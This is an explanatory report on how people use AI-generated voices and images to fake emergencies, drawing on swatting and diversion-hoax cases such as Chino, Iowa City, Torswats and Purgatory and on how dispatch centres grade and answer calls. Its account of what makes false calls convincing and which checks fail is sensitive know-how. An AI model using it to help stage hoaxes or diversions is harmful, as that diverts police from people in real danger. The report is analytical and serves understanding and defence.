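# Synthetic media as a tool for diverting emergency and security resources

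## How a report becomes a deployment

Synthetic media are audio, images or video that someone has made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) to pass for real recordings. People can use them to fake an emergency. A caller with an artificial voice reports a shooting that never happened, or a generated photograph shows a fire in a building that isn't burning. Police, fire or ambulance crews go to the wrong place, and people with real emergencies wait longer. Sometimes the person behind the fake wants to cause that delay by drawing the police to the other side of town.

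False alarms are much older than AI. *Misuse and Abuse of 911* (Sampson, 2004), a guide for the US Justice Department, sorted them into types, from pocket-dialled calls to false reports that criminals phoned in to draw officers away. AI makes fake reports more convincing and lets one person produce many of them with little effort. How much harm they do depends on how emergency services handle them.

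### One call, step by step

A 911 call in the United States, or a 999 call in Britain, goes to an emergency communications centre. A call-taker answers it and a dispatcher sends out units, though in a small centre one person may do both jobs. The American answering standard, whose text appears in Morgan 911's *Learn more about NENA Standards*, requires centres to answer 90% of 911 calls within 15 seconds and recommends 95% within 20. In England, Norfolk Constabulary's *CCR Prioritisation of Demand and Call Grading* (2026) sets a target of 90% of 999 calls within ten seconds.

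Call-takers first ask where the emergency is, then what is happening and who is involved. The state training standard in Virginia DCJS's *Dispatcher Judgment*, in force until 2019, put location first because the line may drop and the phone may not be at the scene. Trainees also learned to pass details to dispatch while the caller was still talking, so units can be moving before the call-taker has heard the whole story.

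Staff then set a priority. Many British forces use a checklist called THRIVE (threat, harm, risk, investigation, vulnerability, engagement). Under West Midlands Police's *Responding to the Public Policy*, in force since February 2026, staff grade an incident as an emergency if, among other things, it is happening now and involves danger to life, violence or the immediate threat of it, or serious injury. They can skip the written assessment if it would delay a response to a crisis. Dispatchers then have four minutes to send someone, and officers should arrive within 15 minutes. The next grade down allows an hour. These targets are local, and a control-room worker in a College of Policing interview gave 20 minutes for the top grade.

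The dispatcher checks which units are free and nearby. Ordinary response officers usually go, but West Midlands Police count every operational unit as available in an emergency and expect officers to be moving within two minutes of the order. A reported shooting or bomb also brings in specialist teams, ambulances and, through an arrangement called mutual aid, neighbouring forces. An opinion piece in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution described the usual American result as patrol officers from several agencies converging with lights and sirens on.

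The last step is clearing the scene, which can take far longer than the call did because officers have to look everywhere to establish that there is no gunman. In 2022 a caller reported a shooting in a classroom at the high school in Alamosa, Colorado. According to Education Week's *'Swatting' Hoaxes Disrupt Schools Across the Country* (2022), an officer ran into the room and found only startled students. Police from several local agencies still had to sweep the hallways, and about an hour passed before students could leave.

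### Why responders don't wait to check

American call-takers treat every call as "legitimate until proven otherwise", in the words of *Managing Swatting in Your Center* (2024), a template from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The trade's own version, quoted in Contact Center Pipeline (2026), is "when in doubt, send them out". Virginia went further and taught dispatchers to send a unit regardless of the person's or address's history.

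Dispatchers have little time to check a report of a school attack before sending police. In the four school attacks that the FBI counted for 2024, police arrived after an average of 1 minute 48 seconds, and the average attack lasted 3 minutes 18 seconds. Campus Safety, a trade magazine, reported those figures from the FBI's *Active Shooter Incidents in the United States, 2024* (2025). Four cases is very few, but most attacks were also short in an older and larger American set, described in an article published by the RCMP (Canada's federal police). Of those with a known duration, 69% were over within five minutes, and 60% of all the attacks ended before police arrived. In a typical case, most of the attack would be over by the time a dispatcher had spent three minutes checking the report.

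Under this rule, call-takers send units even though a report of a gunman in a school is quite likely to be false, because dismissing one real report could cost lives. The FBI counted 24 active-shooter incidents in the whole United States in 2024 and 34 in 2025, according to WaterISAC's *FBI Report* (2026). Public Safety Threat Alliance's *Public Safety Threat Report* (2026) puts the number of verified hoax calls about schools at more than 850 in the 2023–24 school year alone. The comparison is rough, since the FBI's category leaves out many real shootings.

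A deployment reduces cover, the number of units still free to answer the next emergency, for the rest of the area. In a hypothetical town with ten patrol cars on shift, four are already on other jobs, so cover is six. A report of gunfire at a school takes five of those, and cover drops to one. If that last car goes to a road crash, the next caller, with a burglar downstairs, has to rely on whatever a neighbouring force can spare. If the search lasts an hour, as it did in Alamosa, a call of perhaps two minutes uses up five car-hours.

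People whose calls are graded just below emergency lose out first. In the West Midlands, that second grade often covers domestic abuse, hate crime and missing people, and a dispatcher short of cars will leave those calls waiting to respond to a reported shooting. Mutual aid helps the town, but it leaves the neighbouring force with fewer cars for its own area.

Officers sometimes stay deployed after a report has been disproved. In April 2024 a minor from a European country posted threats online against mosques in Oslo, and Norwegian police quickly judged them not credible. Even so, the authorities armed police nationally and kept extra officers at Oslo's mosques until the end of Ramadan, according to the US Joint Counterterrorism Assessment Team's *Evaluating and Responding to Violent Extremist Hoax Threats* (2024). That choice is defensible, because a frightened congregation is a reason to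 send officers even when the threat is a hoax.

### What AI can fake, and how a fake reaches responders

Voice is the most mature of the three kinds. Software can now read any text aloud in a voice that many listeners mistake for human, and it can copy a particular person's voice from a short recording. Systems that hold a conversation and answer questions as they come are ordinary commercial products. Image generators produce photograph-like scenes from a written description and can edit real photographs, for example by adding a fire to a real street. Video generators make short, realistic clips with matching sound. *Swatting* (Prasad, 2024), an article by an emergency manager, warned that a hoaxer could generate the whole audio of a false call for free and add a realistic video with a few more clicks. The tools have improved considerably since then.

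In a survey the Public Safety Threat Alliance ran from December 2025 to January 2026, American emergency communications staff made 262 reports of AI-generated voices in false calls. They judged by ear, from signs such as a robotic tone or a flat cadence. The figure may be too high, because a human reading from a script could sound like that, or too low, because the best synthetic voices don't.

A direct phone call is still the simplest way for a fake to reach an emergency call centre, because every centre answers the phone. Pictures and video are newer routes. The American upgrade known as Next Generation 911 replaces voice-only phone trunks with internet connections, and Hoodline's *Illinois 911 Finally Joins The Future* (2026) reported that all 169 centres in Illinois now run on a system that can carry text, photos and video. That doesn't mean each centre has someone trained to assess the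 video it receives. Delaware has gone further and demonstrated live video from callers, which lets staff judge the size of a fire or count the vehicles in a crash, according to WGMD's *Delaware Launches Upgrades to Enhanced 911 Service*. Cal OES's *Next Generation 9-1-1* indicates that California was still moving to the new system in November 2026. In Britain, 999 takes video calls from people who use sign language.

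These features are useful because a dispatcher who can see a crash can send a better response. They also allow fabricated scenes to reach the people deciding what to send. Contact Center Pipeline forecasts that threats to 911 will include still images, recorded video and streaming video, but it cites no actual case.

British police forces take reports in writing as well. Norfolk Constabulary's staff assess online forms and live-chat messages. When a report needs urgent attendance, they open an incident, grade it and send it for deployment, much as they would for a phone call. West Midlands Police staff their web chat and social media accounts around the clock.

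Some false reports come from people who believe them. Baker's *Swatting and False Emergency Calls*, written for the police-training company Lexipol, describes hoaxers who tell their story to a suicide or domestic-violence hotline, whose staff then ring the police in good faith. The same thing happens when someone sees a fabricated picture online and dials 999. These reports are awkward for call-takers, who have learned to listen for a shifting story or a manner that doesn't fit the event, because the caller is sincere and may be upset.

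Police can also deploy officers in response to a social media post, without an emergency call, as with the Oslo threat. The Joint Counterterrorism Assessment Team puts published threats with images, which are often manipulated or fictitious, in a separate category from false reports to the emergency services.

### Four things that look alike

People use "swatting" for nearly any malicious false report, but its narrower meaning is a false report of violence intended to bring an armed police response to a chosen address. In a public notice of August 2026, the FBI described a shift from swatting over private grudges towards swatting schools, hospitals, places of worship and transport hubs to disrupt them or spread fear. Swatting is common. Of 766 respondents to the Public Safety Threat Alliance's survey, 641 had dealt with at least one case in the past year and 68 with more than ten, though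 the survey was voluntary and people who have had trouble with swatting are more likely to respond. Swatting pulls responders away from real emergencies, which the FBI includes among its harms, but this is a side effect, because the swatter wants the police at the address.

In a diversion hoax, the caller sends responders to one place because something else is planned for another. Sampson distinguished these calls from pranks by motive. Prank callers usually want to watch the police arrive, so they name a spot they can see, whereas diversionary callers want the police out of sight. She saw few ways to recognise a diversionary call. The caller may confess, someone may inform on them, or the police may notice that the caller could not plausibly have seen the emergency from where the call was made. These all tend to happen after the police have set off.

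Official usage blurs swatting and diversion hoaxes. CISA lists diverting police before "a larger event in the community" as one possible goal of swatting. The distinction matters because the danger is in different places. Swatting endangers people at the reported address, where armed officers confront someone who has no idea why they have come. In a diversion hoax, the danger is in the areas the officers have left, so a dispatcher who suspects one should watch the rest of the coverage area.

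Overload means so many reports or deployments that real emergencies have to wait. It doesn't require a chosen address or a second crime. Nobody has to believe the reports either, because a call-taker can't answer anyone else while dismissing a fake. Overload can also happen without malice, as it did twenty years ago when phones in people's pockets clogged American 911 lines with accidental calls.

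Repeated false alarms do a different kind of damage through the cry-wolf effect, a weaker response to a real alarm because earlier ones were false. Plenty of units and open lines may be available, but people have become less willing to use them. Prasad lists "response fatigue" among the hazards of swatting, but he uses the term for repeated calls to one site that draw in more and more mutual aid. Such calls can leave fewer units to cover other emergencies even while everyone still takes each call seriously.

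Two invented cases show the difference between swatting and a diversion hoax. In the first, an artificial voice reports a gunman in a secondary school, and five of the town's six available police cars respond. While officers search the classrooms, a woman across town calls to say that a man is breaking down her door, and she waits eighteen minutes for help. This is swatting, because the caller wanted to watch the lockdown on a live stream and did not plan the woman's wait. In the second, the call is identical but the man at the door is the caller's accomplice, which makes it a diversion hoax. No analysis of the recording could tell the two apart, and software that correctly flagged the voice as synthetic would flag both.

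In a hypothetical case, someone generates a picture of a tower block on fire and posts it for attention. Within minutes, 150 people who believe it is real ring 999. The fire service sends eight engines, and a man with chest pains can't get through to 999. This is overload, although the person who posted the picture never thought about phone lines. Over the next month, three more pictures of burning tower blocks turn out to be fake, so when a fifth arrives, the control room sends only one engine to check. This fire is real, and the other seven engines are idle in their stations. This is the cry-wolf effect, which can weaken the response even when engines and phone lines are free.

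## Fabricated emergencies used to cover another crime

There is enough public information to compare eight American cases in which thieves appear to have used a hoax as a diversion. The best documented is a bank robbery in Chino, California, because a dispatcher, the police chief and federal prosecutors have all described parts of it.

### Chino, 2012

At 10:17 a.m. on 29 February 2012, a man called 911 from a pay phone in Chino, a city east of Los Angeles, and said there was a bomb at a business in the far south of the city. He added, "This is not a drill" (Clinton, 2012, *Calif. Police Warn of Distraction Calls Before Crimes*). Leslie Whitham, who worked in the city's emergency communications centre, said in Urgent Communications' *Diversion calls* that the screen tracking police vehicles then showed all of them near the south end of the city, leaving no cover for the rest of Chino.

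A supervisor then remembered recent FBI guidance about diversion calls. Twenty undercover officers were in the building for a briefing, and the centre sent them out to watch the city's banks. It was a good guess, but none of the officers logged in, so the dispatchers didn't know who was out there or where. Chino also kept its main radio channel clear for emergency traffic during a bomb threat, but the undercover officers all started using it.

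Meanwhile a man in body armour and a ski mask carried an AK-47 into a branch of California Bank and Trust in the middle of the city. He came out at 10:52, met a police officer and opened fire. The bullet hit an artery and shattered the officer's femur, according to *"AK Bandit" Sentenced for Multi-State Crime Spree*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Nebraska. The officer drove himself to hospital and was never able to return to duty. Whitham remembered him screaming into the radio while the dispatchers had no name, call sign or location for him.

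The accounts don't fully agree. Whitham recalled a Tuesday afternoon, but 29 February was a Wednesday and the robbery took place in the morning. She also said that the wounded man was one of the undercover officers, whereas Clinton described him as driving past the bank on patrol. Chino's police chief, Miles Pruitt, gave a version closer to hers in KGO-TV's *Police say Chino bank robber called in bomb threat as diversion*, saying that officers were making safety checks at banks across the city and one of them met the robber during a check. If Pruitt was right, the supervisor's suspicion was correct, and acting on it put an officer in front of a rifle. The response also worked only because 20 spare officers were in the building that morning by luck, not as a planned reserve.

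Police released the recording of the call within days. By January 2013 the reward had risen from $20,000 to as much as $100,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reward offered for ‘AK-47 Bandit’ who shot Chino officer* (2013). The arrest, in June 2017, had nothing to do with the call. A Kansas trooper tried to stop Richard Gathercole over a traffic violation. Gathercole shot at the troopers chasing him, abandoned his car, took a farmer's truck at gunpoint and was arrested at a petrol station in Nebraska. He had left his rifle in the car, and a prosecutor quoted in News Channel Nebraska's *Prosecutor Says Everyday Heroics Brings Down AK-47 Bandit's Crime Spree* (2019) said the rifle tied him to the other robberies.

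A federal judge sentenced him to 35 years for a Nebraska bank robbery and the carjacking, and ordered him to pay $14,018 to the Chino officer. The Flathead Beacon reported that, under the plea deal, other jurisdictions would not prosecute him for the California robberies. So no court has examined the bomb call. Police thought at the time that the robber or an accomplice had made it.

### Seven other cases

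| Place and date | False report | Crime | Distance | Interval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chino, California, 29 February 2012 | Bomb at a business | Bank robbery | South end of the city to the middle | Robber left the bank 35 minutes after the call | Arrest in 2017; 35 years for other crimes |
| Houston, Texas, December 2012 | Gunman in a cinema | Jewellery store robbery | Two blocks | Robbery during the police response | No arrest reported at the time |
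| Lafayette, Louisiana, 16 July 2014 | Bombs in a park and on a university campus | Attempted bank robbery | Not stated | Attempt during the police response | Ten years in prison |
| Iowa City, Iowa, 19 January 2016 | Bomb in a high school | Bank robbery | About 5 miles | 20 minutes | Seven years in prison |
| Park City, Utah, 27 April 2019 | Woman's call for help | Jewellery store burglary | Not stated | Not stated | Unknown |
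| North Huntingdon, Pennsylvania, 22 October 2019 | Gunman and bombs at two high schools | Planned bank robbery | Not stated | Police stopped him on the way | Guilty plea; up to two years in jail |
| Allentown, Pennsylvania, 6 May 2024 | Armed person on a college campus | Bank robbery | About 1.5 miles | Robbery reported during the campus search | One man charged; verdict unknown |
| Park Ridge, New Jersey, date unknown | Shooting at a house | Bank robbery | Not stated | Robbery during the police response | Robber at large when reported |

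Seven of the eight false reports involved a bomb, a gunman or a shooting. The exception was the Park City call, in which a woman asked for help and hung up, and dispatchers couldn't reach her when they called back. A police lieutenant told KPCW (2019) that the call was obviously meant to pull officers out of the downtown area where the burglars were at work.

These hoaxes took little equipment. The Iowa City caller played a recorded message to 911 (Mehaffey, 2017, *Iowa City man receives 7 year sentence for making fake bomb threat*). Two other offenders counted on someone who believed the threat to alert the police. The Lafayette man called a local television station at 5:30 a.m. (U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Louisiana, *Lafayette man sentenced to 10 years in prison for bomb threat*). The man in North Huntingdon wore a rubber mask of a wrinkled old face and passed a note across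 a restaurant counter (Napsha and Peirce, 2019).

The Park Ridge call was swatting as well as a diversion. The caller gave the name of a real householder, and six officers surrounded the house, a neighbour told News 12 New Jersey.

The Iowa City hoax emptied a school of more than 2,000 students, who left on buses while police searched the building. The principal later received about 100 emails from worried parents. The judge ordered the robber to pay $2,269 for the bus company's overtime and $2,855 for school lunches, but these payments do not cover any police time.

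### Whether the hoaxes worked

In three of the eight cases the robbery went wrong. Two bank employees in Lafayette saw a man who seemed to have a gun, ran back to their cars and drove off. Police in North Huntingdon stopped the suspect before he got to the bank. In Chino the hoax made the supervisor think of the banks.

In the other five cases, the thieves at least got away from the scene. It is hard to say how much the false calls helped them, since none of the reports compares the police response with the usual one, and quick robbers can escape before police arrive even without a diversion. The Houston case was unusual because the hoax brought police closer to the robbery but kept them busy. According to IBTimes' *Fake 911 Call Reporting Mass Shooter Distracts Police From Jewelry Store Holdup*, four or five robbers took more than $1 million of jewellery while officers looked for a gunman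 two blocks away. A dispatcher who suspects a diversion therefore needs to consider nearby streets as well as distant parts of the city.

Police identified a suspect in five of the eight cases, mainly because someone had to commit the second crime in person, in front of staff and cameras. The Iowa City robber was a customer of the bank he robbed. In North Huntingdon, restaurant staff who witnessed the hoax described the masked man and gave police pictures of his car, according to TribLive, so police had these leads before any robbery took place.

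A false report can also bring a longer sentence than the robbery itself. The Iowa City man received five years for the threat and two for the robbery, the Associated Press (2017) reported. His lawyer asked for the terms to run together, but the prosecutor argued that these were two separate crimes affecting thousands of people, and the judge agreed to consecutive sentences. In North Huntingdon, prosecutors dropped the attempted robbery charges, and the guilty plea covered the threats, theft and possessing tools for a crime.

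### Why eight cases say little about how common this is

Solved cases are easier to find because arrests and sentences produce press releases and court reports. An unsolved robbery that nobody linked to a false call would appear in the news as an ordinary robbery. The figure of five suspects out of eight therefore doesn't show how often such offenders are caught.

Intent is also hard to establish. Only the Iowa City robber is on record as admitting in court that he made the call to distract the police. Federal prosecutors said the Lafayette man, who was sentenced for both the threat and the attempted robbery, had the same motive. In the other cases, the police mostly inferred the motive from the timing. IBTimes wrote that the Houston robbers had clearly exploited the Sandy Hook school shooting a few days earlier, but gave no evidence beyond the dates.

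Allentown is the most recent case and illustrates the difficulty. Police went to Muhlenberg College at about 12:15 p.m. after an anonymous report of an armed person, and the bank robbery was reported while they were still there, according to Bryant's *Telford man charged in regards to bank robbery*. The college and four schools were locked down for about an hour. The local news report *Convicted bank robber accused in Allentown heist* said that the suspect was charged with making terroristic threats. That charge doesn't establish that the suspect called 911, because threatening bank staff could also lead to it. Campus Alert Archive's *A Hoax Designed to Move the Police*, a compilation of news reports, quotes police as saying only that the call "may have been a diversion".

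Some of these overlaps could be coincidences. Suppose a large city has 20 bank robberies and ten hoaxes a year, all within the 2,000 or so hours when banks are open, and each hoax occupies the police for an hour. Any one robbery then has a ten in 2,000, or 0.5%, chance of overlapping with a hoax, so the city should expect an accidental overlap about once in ten years. A detective there who saw an overlap would have good reason to suspect a plan. But 50 such cities would have about five accidental overlaps a year between them, and someone collecting cases nationally would come across them all. Coincidence is less likely when the two scenes are close together, which strengthens the inference of a planned diversion in Allentown and Houston.

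Nobody publishes a count of diversion crimes. Clinton reported that investigators thought the Chino case might be the start of a new trend, but a Chino lieutenant said it was unique for his city. Urgent Communications stated that diversion calls were becoming more frequent but gave no figures. Any estimate of the risk therefore lacks a reliable figure for how often these crimes happened before AI.

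### A real attack that came first: Oslo and Utøya

None of the eight cases led to a public inquiry that worked out how long the diversion delayed the police. Norway held such an inquiry after the attacks of 22 July 2011, although the first event was a real attack. Anders Behring Breivik, a far-right terrorist, set off a car bomb outside government offices in Oslo at 3:25 p.m. He then travelled to the lake island of Utøya and opened fire at a summer camp run by the Labour Party's youth wing. The two attacks killed 77 people.

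The police response at Utøya was slow. The first reports of shooting came at 5:25 p.m., and the elite Delta unit landed on the island at 6:27, according to RNZ (2012). That was 35 minutes after the first local patrol had reached the lakeshore, a delay the inquiry's chairwoman called "unacceptable", The Journal reported. A natural explanation would be that the bomb had drawn the police to Oslo.

The 22 July Commission (2012) found that the bomb brought more police to Utøya, and sooner, than would otherwise have come. Delta had already mobilised at the government buildings and left for the island as soon as the alert came. On an ordinary Friday afternoon, it would have taken longer to assemble and had fewer officers. The commission added that if the shooting had been an isolated attack later that evening, the nearby police station at Hønefoss would also have had fewer and less well-trained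 officers on duty.

The commission blamed the delay on leadership and communication far more than on a shortage of officers. Police from several districts set out but misunderstood where to meet. The boat carrying some of them was still heading for the old meeting point when colleagues hailed it. Poor radio coverage added to the confusion, and the local operations centre was understaffed and overwhelmed by calls. RNZ reported that a boat captain offered his vessel within five minutes of the first reports and that nobody acted on the offer.

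The bomb made it harder for the police to anticipate the second attack. Ten minutes after the explosion, a witness reported a man in police uniform who was holding a pistol and behaving strangely, and gave the number plate of the van he got into. The person who took the call realised it was important and took the message to the operations centre. It lay there for 20 minutes before someone passed it on, and then nobody read it for another two hours, according to the commission's chairwoman (Taipei Times, 2012). By then Breivik was shooting people on the island. The commission also found that police didn't use their existing plans for roadblocks and rapid mobilisation after a terrorist attack.

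Chino had a similar problem on a much smaller scale. Enough officers were out, but the dispatchers didn't know where they were. In both places the first event occupied the people coordinating the response, and extra officers couldn't make up for that. The comparison is limited because the Norwegian attacks were two hours apart, which gave Delta time to assemble, whereas the Iowa City robbery came 20 minutes after the call. A short gap gives specialist units little chance to mobilise, so the police have only whatever patrol cars are still free.

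### No confirmed case with synthetic media

Four searches in December 2026, two of the web and two of news reports, found no confirmed case in which someone used synthetic media to cover a simultaneous crime. The Iowa City recording comes closest among the eight cases, but Mehaffey doesn't say whose voice is on it or how the robber made it.

This is weaker evidence than it may seem. Of the seven cases with known dates, only Allentown falls in the period when convincing artificial voices were cheap and easy to get. Published accounts do not describe that caller's voice, so it could have been synthetic, though there is no evidence that it was. Police who have solved a robbery may also have little reason to analyse the false call that came before it.

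The older cases also suggest that robbers may not need AI for this. All eight false reports got a response, and the people who made them had either never heard of a voice generator or could have managed without one. The difficult part was the robbery, which still requires someone to walk into a bank or a shop. AI would change more if it led many more people to try a diversion, or if emergency services became so doubtful about calls that only an elaborate fake would convince them.

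People have used synthetic media to send police to emergencies that didn't exist. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 524* describes Torswats, a Telegram account that reportedly sold swatting calls made with computer-generated voices, some of which led to school lockdowns and armed responses. Police in Salem, Massachusetts, told Good Morning America that they had investigated three incidents in which AI-generated pictures of an intruder convinced people a break-in was under way. No report links any of these calls to a second crime elsewhere.

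## Synthetic voices on emergency lines

The recorded threat that emptied the Iowa City school couldn't answer questions. Callers solved this problem with speech software. A person listened to the call-taker and typed replies, which a program read out in an artificial voice. This disguised the caller's voice but caused a pause before every answer.

Software can now also respond to what the call-taker says. One program turns the call-taker's words into text, a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) composes a reply, and another program speaks it. Some newer systems use a single model that takes in and produces sound, which shortens the pauses and handles interruptions better. Vijay Balasubramaniyan told AARP, the American organisation for older people, that scammers are replacing their call-centre staff with such systems. He runs Pindrop, which sells protection against voice fraud,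 so he has an interest in making the threat sound serious.

A synthetic voice is useful to a false caller mainly as a disguise. A caller who uses his own voice leaves the police a recording that reveals his accent and rough age, and a relative or classmate may recognise it. A synthetic voice hides these clues and can make a teenager sound like a grown man. The software can also make repeated calls without its delivery getting worse, and if it answers questions by itself, nobody has to stay on the line.

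Emergency lines have received many calls that used artificial voices, but it is hard to tell how many of the callers also let AI conduct the conversation. In March 2026 someone used an AI-generated voice to demand $10,000 from a police dispatch centre and threaten to set off a bomb, according to the Public Safety Threat Alliance. The caller refused to give any personal information. The Alliance doesn't say whether a person was typing the replies.

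### What a better voice leaves unchanged

The caller still has to name a real place, and he is usually somewhere else. If he names a school, a call-taker can ring its office on a number the centre already holds. This check, known as a call-back, works however convincing the voice is, because the caller has no part in it. The Alliance warns that internet phone services defeat call-backs, since they let people get a number and discard it within seconds. That makes it harder to ring the caller back, but it doesn't affect calls to the school, whose number stays the same.

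Real shootings in busy places produce many calls. If one person reports gunfire in a full library and nobody else calls within a couple of minutes, call-takers have reason to doubt the report, however frightened the caller sounds.

Location checks can mislead police when an honest caller reports a false emergency. In November 2025 a woman in Lawrence, Kansas, got a call that showed her mother's number. The caller claimed that someone was threatening her mother with a gun, and the woman heard a voice in the background that sounded like her mother's. She called 911. This was a relayed report, a false emergency that a deceived person passes on in good faith. Officers tracked the mother's phone to her workplace, saw it start to move and pulled over a car. The emergency was an AI scam, according to Axios' *AI scams create new risks for police* (2025). A phone leaving a workplace looks the same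 on a map whether a kidnapper or its owner is driving, so accurate location data seemed to support a false story.

Fraudsters ran this kind of fake kidnapping for years with an accomplice sobbing in the background. A copy of the supposed victim's voice is more likely to convince a close relative, who would otherwise be best placed to notice the fake.

### Torswats

In February 2023 a caller with a panicked male voice told police in Dubuque, Iowa, that he had placed explosives in a local school. When the operator questioned him, he repeated the sentence almost word for word, then named Hempstead High School. The school locked down, and police searched it but found nothing. A Dubuque police spokesman confirmed to Vice that the voice was automated or synthesised.

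Vice connected the call to Torswats, a Telegram account that sold swatting. The account charged $75 to shut down a school and $50 for an "extreme swatting", with the promise that police would handcuff the victim and search the house. Returning customers got a discount. Iowa authorities charged a 16-year-old boy who had allegedly ordered the Hempstead threats, but the account kept posting.

Torswats had uploaded at least 35 recordings of calls, and in all but two the voice seemed to be synthetic. Most used the same male voice, and several used a woman's. The replies changed in close to real time when operators asked for a name or location. Vice couldn't establish whether the voices came from an AI tool or another kind of speech software, so the case is good evidence about artificial voices but weaker evidence about AI.

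The operator also seems not to have needed a synthetic voice. In April 2023 the account posted a call that he described as one of the first "with my own voice in a long time". He added that he had forgotten to cut his laugh from the end. The recording didn't sound synthetic, and it opened with much the same script as the others.

Federal prosecutors later identified him as Alan Filion, of Lancaster, California. *United States of America v. Alan W. Filion* (2024), the charge against him, lists "Torswats" among six aliases. He was 15 when the calls began in August 2022 and 17 when prosecutors filed the charge in October 2024. He had made more than 375 calls by January 2024.

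Filion pleaded guilty to four counts, each with a maximum of five years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Teenager Pleads Guilty in Florida to Making Hundreds of ‘Swatting’ Calls*. Three counts covered threats to a high school in Washington state, a historically Black college or university in Florida and a religious institution in Sanford, Florida. The fourth covered a call to a police dispatch number in Texas, in which he posed as a senior federal law-enforcement officer, gave the officer's real home address, claimed to have killed the officer's mother and threatened to kill any police who came. The U.S. Department of Justice (2025) reported that a federal judge sentenced him on 11 February 2025 to 48 months in prison and three years of supervised release.

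The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Teenager Sentenced to 48 Months in Prison for Nationwide Swatting Spree* reports that Filion wanted large deployments and that his calls made officers and dispatchers unavailable for other emergencies. Prosecutors gave no example of an emergency that had to wait. They described his motives as profit and recreation, so the reduced emergency coverage was a side effect, as it usually is in swatting. Their announcement doesn't mention an artificial voice.

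### Purgatory and the universities

On 21 August 2025, new students and their families were gathering for an opening Mass at Villanova University, near Philadelphia. At about 4:30 p.m. the county's emergency centre took a call reporting a gunman on campus, and the university sent an alert five minutes later. Students barricaded doors with furniture. The all-clear came at 6 p.m., and the university's president called the report a cruel hoax.

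A hoax caller had reported a gunman in the library of the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga about four hours earlier. Dispatchers there noted "two gunshots fired during the call". The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit that shares threat information with public bodies, attributes both hoaxes to a group called Purgatory. In *Information Sharing Following College Active Shooter Reports*, its analysts judge it very likely that the group targeted at least ten universities between 21 and 25 August. News outlets reported matching calls at two more universities on 25 August, which may explain why WHYY's *After Villanova shooting hoax, fake reports of active shooters stir fear* gives a figure of at least 12 campuses. The calls to the ten universities came over five days, although the Public Safety Threat Alliance describes them as hit "simultaneously".

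The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Purgatory belonged to the Com, an online network that combines extremism, cybercrime and child abuse. Evan Strauss, a founder of an earlier group with the same name, pleaded guilty in July 2025 to conspiracy, cyberstalking and making threats, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Virginia Man Pleads Guilty to Federal Swatting Charges*. His plea came a month before the university calls.

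The sound of the calls is unusually well documented because researchers from the Global Project Against Hate and Extremism (GPAHE) were listening. On the evening of the Villanova hoax, a man using the name "Gores" invited the group's chat members to a voice call on Discord. He then rang the security office at Bucknell University in Pennsylvania and claimed he was in the library and had just seen a tall man with what looked like an AR-15 rifle. The woman who answered promised to send police, and his audience snickered. GPAHE immediately told Bucknell that the call was a hoax.

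Gores then called several places in Michigan, sometimes with a shotgun blast in the background. The police departments there realised the calls were false. GPAHE also counted numerous failed attempts before the group boasted on 25 August that it had caused lockdowns at the University of Colorado Boulder and Kansas State University.

A New York Post article that CIS promoted on its website, *Here's who is behind terrifying AI-enhanced 'swatting' spree at US universities* (2025), described these calls as AI-enhanced, but the detailed accounts don't support that. GPAHE describes a man speaking to the security office, and the CIS case study mentions an internet phone service and gunshot sounds but no artificial voice. Some of the other calls may have used one, but the public evidence suggests that Purgatory carried out its swatting with a human voice and a sound effect.

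The gunshot sounds probably helped the callers more than a synthetic voice would have. The Public Safety Threat Alliance considers recorded gunfire and screaming in the background far more dangerous than an AI-generated voice, because they overcome a call-taker's scepticism. At Villanova, several more calls with gunshot-like sounds followed the first, so the centre seemed to have the additional witnesses that a hoax usually lacks. Live streamers then added to the confusion in good faith, saying they had heard police radio traffic about a gunshot victim. They withdrew the claim when police said nobody was hurt. After an alert goes out, dispatchers can learn much less from the number of reports than before it.

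On 30 April 2026, prosecutors announced charges against a juvenile who had identified himself as a member of Purgatory. They said he had picked the universities at random, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Charges Announced Against Member of Online Cybercriminal Group “Purgatory”*. These are allegations. The law forbids officials to name him. CIS reports that the group has been inactive since late 2025 but that some members have joined similar groups.

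Gores told Wired that Purgatory would make a hoax threat against a school for $20, a price that rose to $95 after the publicity. He also said the group had earned about $100,000 since 21 August, according to FOX 29's *Online group responsible for hoax active shooter calls at US universities*. That figure is hard to believe, because even at $95 each it would take more than 1,000 paid school hoaxes within days, and analysts had found ten or twelve. Gores also had a reason to exaggerate, since he was advertising the group's services.

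### What call-takers thought they heard

The Public Safety Threat Alliance and APCO, the US association for emergency communications staff, jointly ran the survey behind the figure of 262 AI-generated voices, and their report is dated June 2026. Of the 766 respondents, 65 had dealt with no swatting in the past year, and 60 couldn't say because their centres had no way to track it. Motorola Solutions, which sells call-handling systems, set up the Alliance, and the report recommends spending on such systems.

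It isn't clear whether 262 is a number of respondents or of calls. The report calls them "instances", but its figures for other tactics are numbers of respondents, so this one probably is too. If so, about a third of those who answered had come across at least one voice they took for AI, and the number of calls is unknown. If 262 is the number of calls, it would be a small share of the total. Of the 641 respondents with incidents, 473 reported one to five, 100 reported six to ten, and 68 reported more than ten. That makes at least 1,821 incidents, so the voices would account for at most 14% of them.

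The larger difficulty is that staff judged by ear and could mistake other human callers for machines, not just a hoaxer reading from a script. A bad internet connection makes a human voice sound metallic. Some people who cannot speak use devices that talk for them, so a robotic voice on an emergency line may belong to someone in real trouble.

People also miss good fakes. AARP cites a 2025 British study in which participants correctly identified AI-generated images and cloned voices 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. Call-takers have more practice at listening and can ask questions, but they hear the voice over a phone line and have seconds to decide.

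A count of synthetic voices based on staff judgement can fall while the real number rises. Suppose 100 of 1,000 hoax calls use a synthetic voice. Staff recognise half of those and wrongly suspect one in ten of the 900 human callers. They report 140 AI voices, of which 90 are human, so the total is too high even though they missed 50 synthetic ones. Suppose also that two years later 400 of 1,000 hoax calls are synthetic, but the voices have improved so much that staff recognise only one in ten. If staff still wrongly suspect one in ten of the human callers, they report 100 AI voices, down from 140, although the real number has quadrupled.

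The figure of 262 supports the conclusion that many American call-takers have dealt with voices that sounded artificial to them, and given the Dubuque confirmation, some of them were surely right. It can't establish what share of hoaxes use AI. It also can't show a trend, because it comes from a single survey and, as the survey's organisers acknowledge, agencies define and log swatting differently.

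### Success, frequency and tracing

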